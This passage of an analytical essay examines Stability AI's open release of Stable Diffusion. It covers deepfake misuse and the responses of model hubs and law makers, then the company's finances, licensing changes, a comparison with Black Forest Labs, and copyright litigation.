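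The usual defence of a developer in this position is that its caution would achieve little while others release unfiltered models. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that small obstacles matter because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who use whatever is easiest to find. They compare the problem to online piracy, citing research which concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the material.

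The piracy comparison supports action by hubs better than it supports action by developers. A hub that deletes an abusive model makes it harder to find, much as a search engine does when it removes a link. A developer that releases a filtered model doesn't make older, unfiltered ones any harder to find. A developer's precautions therefore matter most when a new ability is first released, before users have an alternative. Stability and its partners were in that position in August 2022 but not by November. They also had the means to filter the training data in August, since Stability did so for version 2 soon afterwards. If Runway had agreed, an earlier filter would probably have reduced casual misuse until an unfiltered rival appeared, though how long that would have taken is guesswork.

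### A closed model with weak controls

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that keeping a model closed is not enough to prevent this kind of abuse. In late December 2025 people began using its image editor on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. A researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, according to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite. xAI had already chosen to let Grok make sexual videos, which few leading closed generators allow. DALL-E 2, also closed, had no comparable record of abuse, so the difference lay in how OpenAI and xAI used their control over their models.

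Grok is evidence against any claim that closed models are inherently safe. Open release may still add risk, because the owner of a closed model can change its behaviour for every user at once, which Stability cannot do with models it has released. Musk's social network X, where the pictures appeared, restricted some of them after a public outcry, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make the images.

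### Hub bans and legal duties

Hubs can still remove models that a developer can no longer recall. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The models they saved amounted to about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai, so the ban may have made most of them harder to get, unless other archives kept the rest.

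One such archive, CivArchive, lists models from many hubs and publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 restricted models there, of which 997, or 12 percent, had already disappeared from Civitai after bans. These were about 4 percent of their whole collection. They also recorded a surge in models added to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. Many of the archived files were stored on Hugging Face, and 424 accounts had uploaded the ones the researchers traced. Hugging Face could therefore remove much of this material by acting against those accounts.

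British law now prohibits adapting a model to produce child sexual abuse material and distributing such a model, and anyone who develops one for hyper-realistic material faces up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. A hub that knowingly hosted such a model would seem to be at legal risk. The prohibitions do not obviously apply to a company whose general-purpose model someone else later adapts.

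The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of May 2025, covers the publication of intimate pictures, not the models that produce them. Hawkins and colleagues described European Union rules that require developers to make synthetic pictures identifiable, for example with watermarks, and platforms to act on complaints about content. In October 2026, the IWF was still urging the EU to do more about AI-generated abuse material.

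Arkansas has gone further than any of these. A law it enacted in April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer did not have "reasonable safeguards" against such use. For a closed model, those safeguards could include blocking requests and suspending users. A developer of open weights would have to rely mainly on what it did before release, and a court would have to decide whether filtering the training data was a reasonable safeguard when users could undo its effects.

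## Whether open release could pay for itself

Stability AI gave away its models' weights and expected to pay for filtering data and training new models by selling services built around the weights. Its first product was DreamStudio, a program that made Stable Diffusion easier to use. The company also tried charging developers to run its models on its servers. Semafor's *Stability AI is on shaky ground as it burns through cash* (2023) describes other early ideas, including consulting for companies that wanted to adopt AI and opening offices in countries whose sovereign wealth funds would invest in Stability in return. The company seems to have dropped the plan to open offices by April 2023.

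In October 2022 Stability announced that it had raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion, mostly because of a model that was two months old. Smaller investors had valued it at $100 million only weeks before, according to Mathews and Garfinkle's Fortune article, *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder and tech investors* (2024). The company had fallen behind on its payments to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and caught up only when the new investors arrived. Semafor reported that another large AWS bill came due almost immediately. Stability had committed to spending $75 million with AWS, and Mostaque had personally guaranteed that sum.

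### Income and costs in 2023

In October 2023 Stability's managers forecast revenue of $11 million for the year against costs of $153 million. Forbes obtained the forecast, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* repeats the cost breakdown of $99 million for computing and $54 million for staff. Revenue would have covered about a ninth of the computing bill. Even with free computing, it would have covered only a fifth of staff costs.

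Sales were rising, though from a very low level. Fortune (2023) reported revenue of $1.2 million for August and Mostaque's statement that the company was on course for $3 million in November. Stability was spending about $8 million a month at the time, well below the forecast's average of nearly $13 million. Unpaid bills may account for some of the difference. Data Center Dynamics, which also drew on the Forbes documents, reported that Stability had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay its $7 million August bill on time. It also owed Google Cloud $1 million and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, $600,000.

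For 2024, Stability expected to earn $139 million by reselling computing power, about 98 percent of its projected revenue, which left roughly $3 million for everything else it sold. That is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's claim of $3 million in a single month, unless his figure already included income from computing. Either way, a year after the $101 million round, Stability was not planning to rely on its models to cover its costs.

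### The rescue and the tighter licences

Coatue, one of the two lead investors, demanded in October 2023 that Mostaque resign and that the company look for a buyer. He controlled a majority of the votes and stayed until March 2024. By then the core researchers behind Stable Diffusion had also resigned. In the first quarter of 2024, Stability took in less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million and owed cloud providers nearly $100 million, according to figures from The Information cited in The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*.

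A group of investors led by Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, rescued the company in June with a funding round reportedly worth $80 million. They appointed Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual-effects studio Weta Digital, as chief executive. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that suppliers also forgave more than $100 million of debt and released Stability from $300 million of future spending commitments.

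Stability also began to charge some of the companies that used its weights:

- **August 2022:** The original licence let anyone use Stable Diffusion commercially without paying.
- **June 2024:** Stability released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium free for non-commercial use only. Small businesses had to pay from $20 a month and larger ones needed a separate agreement, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) explains.
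- **July 2024:** After users complained about the licence, and about how badly the model drew human bodies, Stability made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million. Stability AI's *License Update* says that companies above that limit must buy a licence.
- **October 2024:** Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out on the same terms, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

Under the revised licence, Stability lets hobbyists and small firms keep using the models but asks successful businesses to pay a fee. It relies on those businesses to come forward, however, and they can avoid the fee by building on older versions released under the original licence.

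In December 2024 Akkaraju told a conference that the company had no debt and "triple digit growth", but he did not disclose its revenue. Hays reported the remarks in Fortune's *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing by 'triple digits'* (2024). The British company's accounts, filed later and summarized in Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, show turnover of £43.9 million for 2024, which is about $56 million, or five times the forecast for 2023. They also show liabilities £41.7 million greater than assets at the end of the year, which does not suggest that the company had become financially strong. Akkaraju may still have been right about debt, because liabilities include more than loans and the company may owe some of the money to its American parent.

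### What Stability sells now

In August 2026 Stability AI raised another $76 million from investors including the games publisher Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony. The company said it had raised $232 million since Akkaraju's appointment, more than twice the amount of its 2022 round. It did not disclose a valuation.

The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* notes that the company now has a much narrower purpose. It makes tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment, and has closed its London office. Its main product is Stable Audio, which musicians can use on the web or inside their editing software. The company also charges customers to use its image, video and 3D models through its servers, sells licences to companies that want to run the models themselves, and does custom work.

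Stability still releases models openly. In May 2026 it launched Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models that it says it trained entirely on licensed material. The record companies Universal and Warner worked with Stability before they invested in it. The licensed data probably interested them more than the open weights did, so their investment is weak evidence that giving models away has become profitable.

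### Free copies or bad management

One explanation for Stability's losses is that an open-weight developer pays to train a model that anyone can then sell. A competitor can host the model and charge less because it has no research costs to recover. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, says Stability earns money from convenience, performance and features for large customers rather than from exclusive control of a model. Other hosts can offer much the same things.

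Hosting AI models can be a large business. Fal.ai runs more than 600 models for developers, and Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) rose from $25 million at the end of 2024 to $400 million in February 2026. The estimate covers closed models as well as open ones, so it doesn't measure how much income the developers of open models lost. Most of the growth also came after Stability's crisis.

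Red Hat built a large business selling support for Linux, which is free, but as Semafor pointed out, it did not have to pay for supercomputers to train AI models. Volunteers and other companies also contribute to Linux, whereas Stability largely paid for each new generation of its models itself.

Free copies were not Stability's only problem, however. Midjourney's closed service was ahead of its rivals in image generation by April 2023, according to people Semafor described as briefed on the numbers. Stability had its own service, so it was also losing to a more popular competitor, which better management might have prevented.

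There is plenty of evidence of poor management. Former employees told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company had no structure and no clear business strategy. Semafor reported that Mostaque gave researchers expensive server time without oversight. Talks with Samsung, Snap and Canva, all potentially large customers, ended without a deal. Lightspeed, the other lead investor, complained that financial figures it received did not match what it had heard earlier. In June 2023, Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied.

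Mostaque has conceded that Stability began to concentrate on revenue only in late 2023, and that he made mistakes in running the team. In his defence he pointed out that the company had built leading models of several kinds within two years, while OpenAI had "7 years and over a billion to build, plus Microsoft". Stability had no partner of that size to cover its computing costs. But the original Stable Diffusion, which made the company famous, had cost only about a twelfth of the $99 million a year it was later spending on computing, even including experiments. Costs were higher later because the company chose to work on language, audio, video and other models at the same time, and because it also had to serve customers.

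### The comparison with Black Forest Labs

Robin Rombach and other former Stability researchers founded Black Forest Labs in Germany in 2024. The company publishes the weights of some of its Flux image models, but keeps the strongest ones private and sells access to them. In its latest large funding round, it raised $300 million at a $3.25 billion valuation (Tech.eu, *Black Forest Labs secures $300M Series B at $3.25B valuation*, 2025). By February 2026, Fortune was describing it as one of Europe's most valuable AI companies (Lazarus, *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable AI companies*, 2026).

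Sacra's *Black Forest Labs* estimates the company's annualised revenue at $96 million in August 2025, a year after it released its first model. The next month, Meta signed a $140 million contract with Black Forest Labs, which brought the total value of the company's contracts to about $300 million. Its customers also include Adobe, Canva and Snap. Stability had failed to sign Canva and Snap, among others. Black Forest Labs had only about 50 employees when it raised funding, according to Particle News.

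Black Forest Labs, with many of the same people, built a much larger business than Stability in about the same time, while still releasing some weights. That counts against the idea that openness doomed Stability. It also suggests that Stability spent far too much. The $96 million a year that Black Forest Labs was earning in 2025 would not have covered Stability's computing bill for 2023, let alone its staff.

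But Black Forest Labs did not try Stability's original plan. It charges for its best model, and nobody outside the company knows how much of its revenue comes from the models it keeps private. It also started two years later, when large companies were more willing to buy image generators, and it has raised some $450 million from investors. Its sales of $96 million do not show that it makes a profit.

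On balance, mismanagement best explains the size of Stability's losses, and releasing the weights for free helps explain why it struggled to increase revenue. Revenue grew about fivefold in 2024, but new managers and stricter licences arrived within weeks of each other, so it is unclear which contributed more to the growth. The two businesses that have since attracted investors, Stability under its new managers and Black Forest Labs, both charge for something that users cannot download and use commercially for free.

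### Copyright claims

Stability's openness about training data also led to legal costs. Artists and photographers could search LAION's public collection for their own work, which they could not do with secret data. A group of artists sued Stability in California in January 2023, and the photo licensing company Getty Images sued it in England and the United States.

The English High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim in November 2025, holding that the model was not itself an infringing copy because its weights do not store the photographs. The judge did find limited infringement of Getty's trade marks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated pictures. Mills (2026) observes in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that Stability AI could not shift that liability to its users.

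In November 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to reverse the copyright decision, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal matters especially to open developers. If a model can be an infringing copy, a company that offers its weights for download in Britain is distributing that copy, while the owner of a closed model can keep the weights on a server abroad.

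The American cases have not settled whether the training was lawful. A judge allowed the artists' main copyright claims to proceed in August 2024, and Getty moved its American case to California a year later. In July 2026 a car-photography company, Evox, sued Stability, Runway and the art site DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, as Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports. The risk of such suits comes more from using unlicensed data and letting people find out than from publishing weights. The artists also sued Midjourney, which kept its model closed, so staying closed did not fully protect a company.

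### What the community gained

Advocates of openness can reply that the release should be judged by its value to the public rather than by Stability's accounts. If the company had gone bankrupt, people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion could still have used it and the tools volunteers had built around it. Akkaraju said the investors and others who agreed to the 2024 rescue saw Stability as "too important to the ecosystem to fail". On the advocates' view, the investors and cloud companies paid for a public good, much as governments pay for basic research, and the public may have gained far more than those investors and companies lost.

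That is a reasonable defence of the 2022 release, but it does less to support Mostaque's promise that open models would provide lasting competition, because somebody has to pay for the next model. A company that earns money when people use open models might be willing to. In March 2024 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked publicly whether his company should buy Stability and release Stable Diffusion 3 openly. Delangue and Mostaque held private talks but did not reach a deal.
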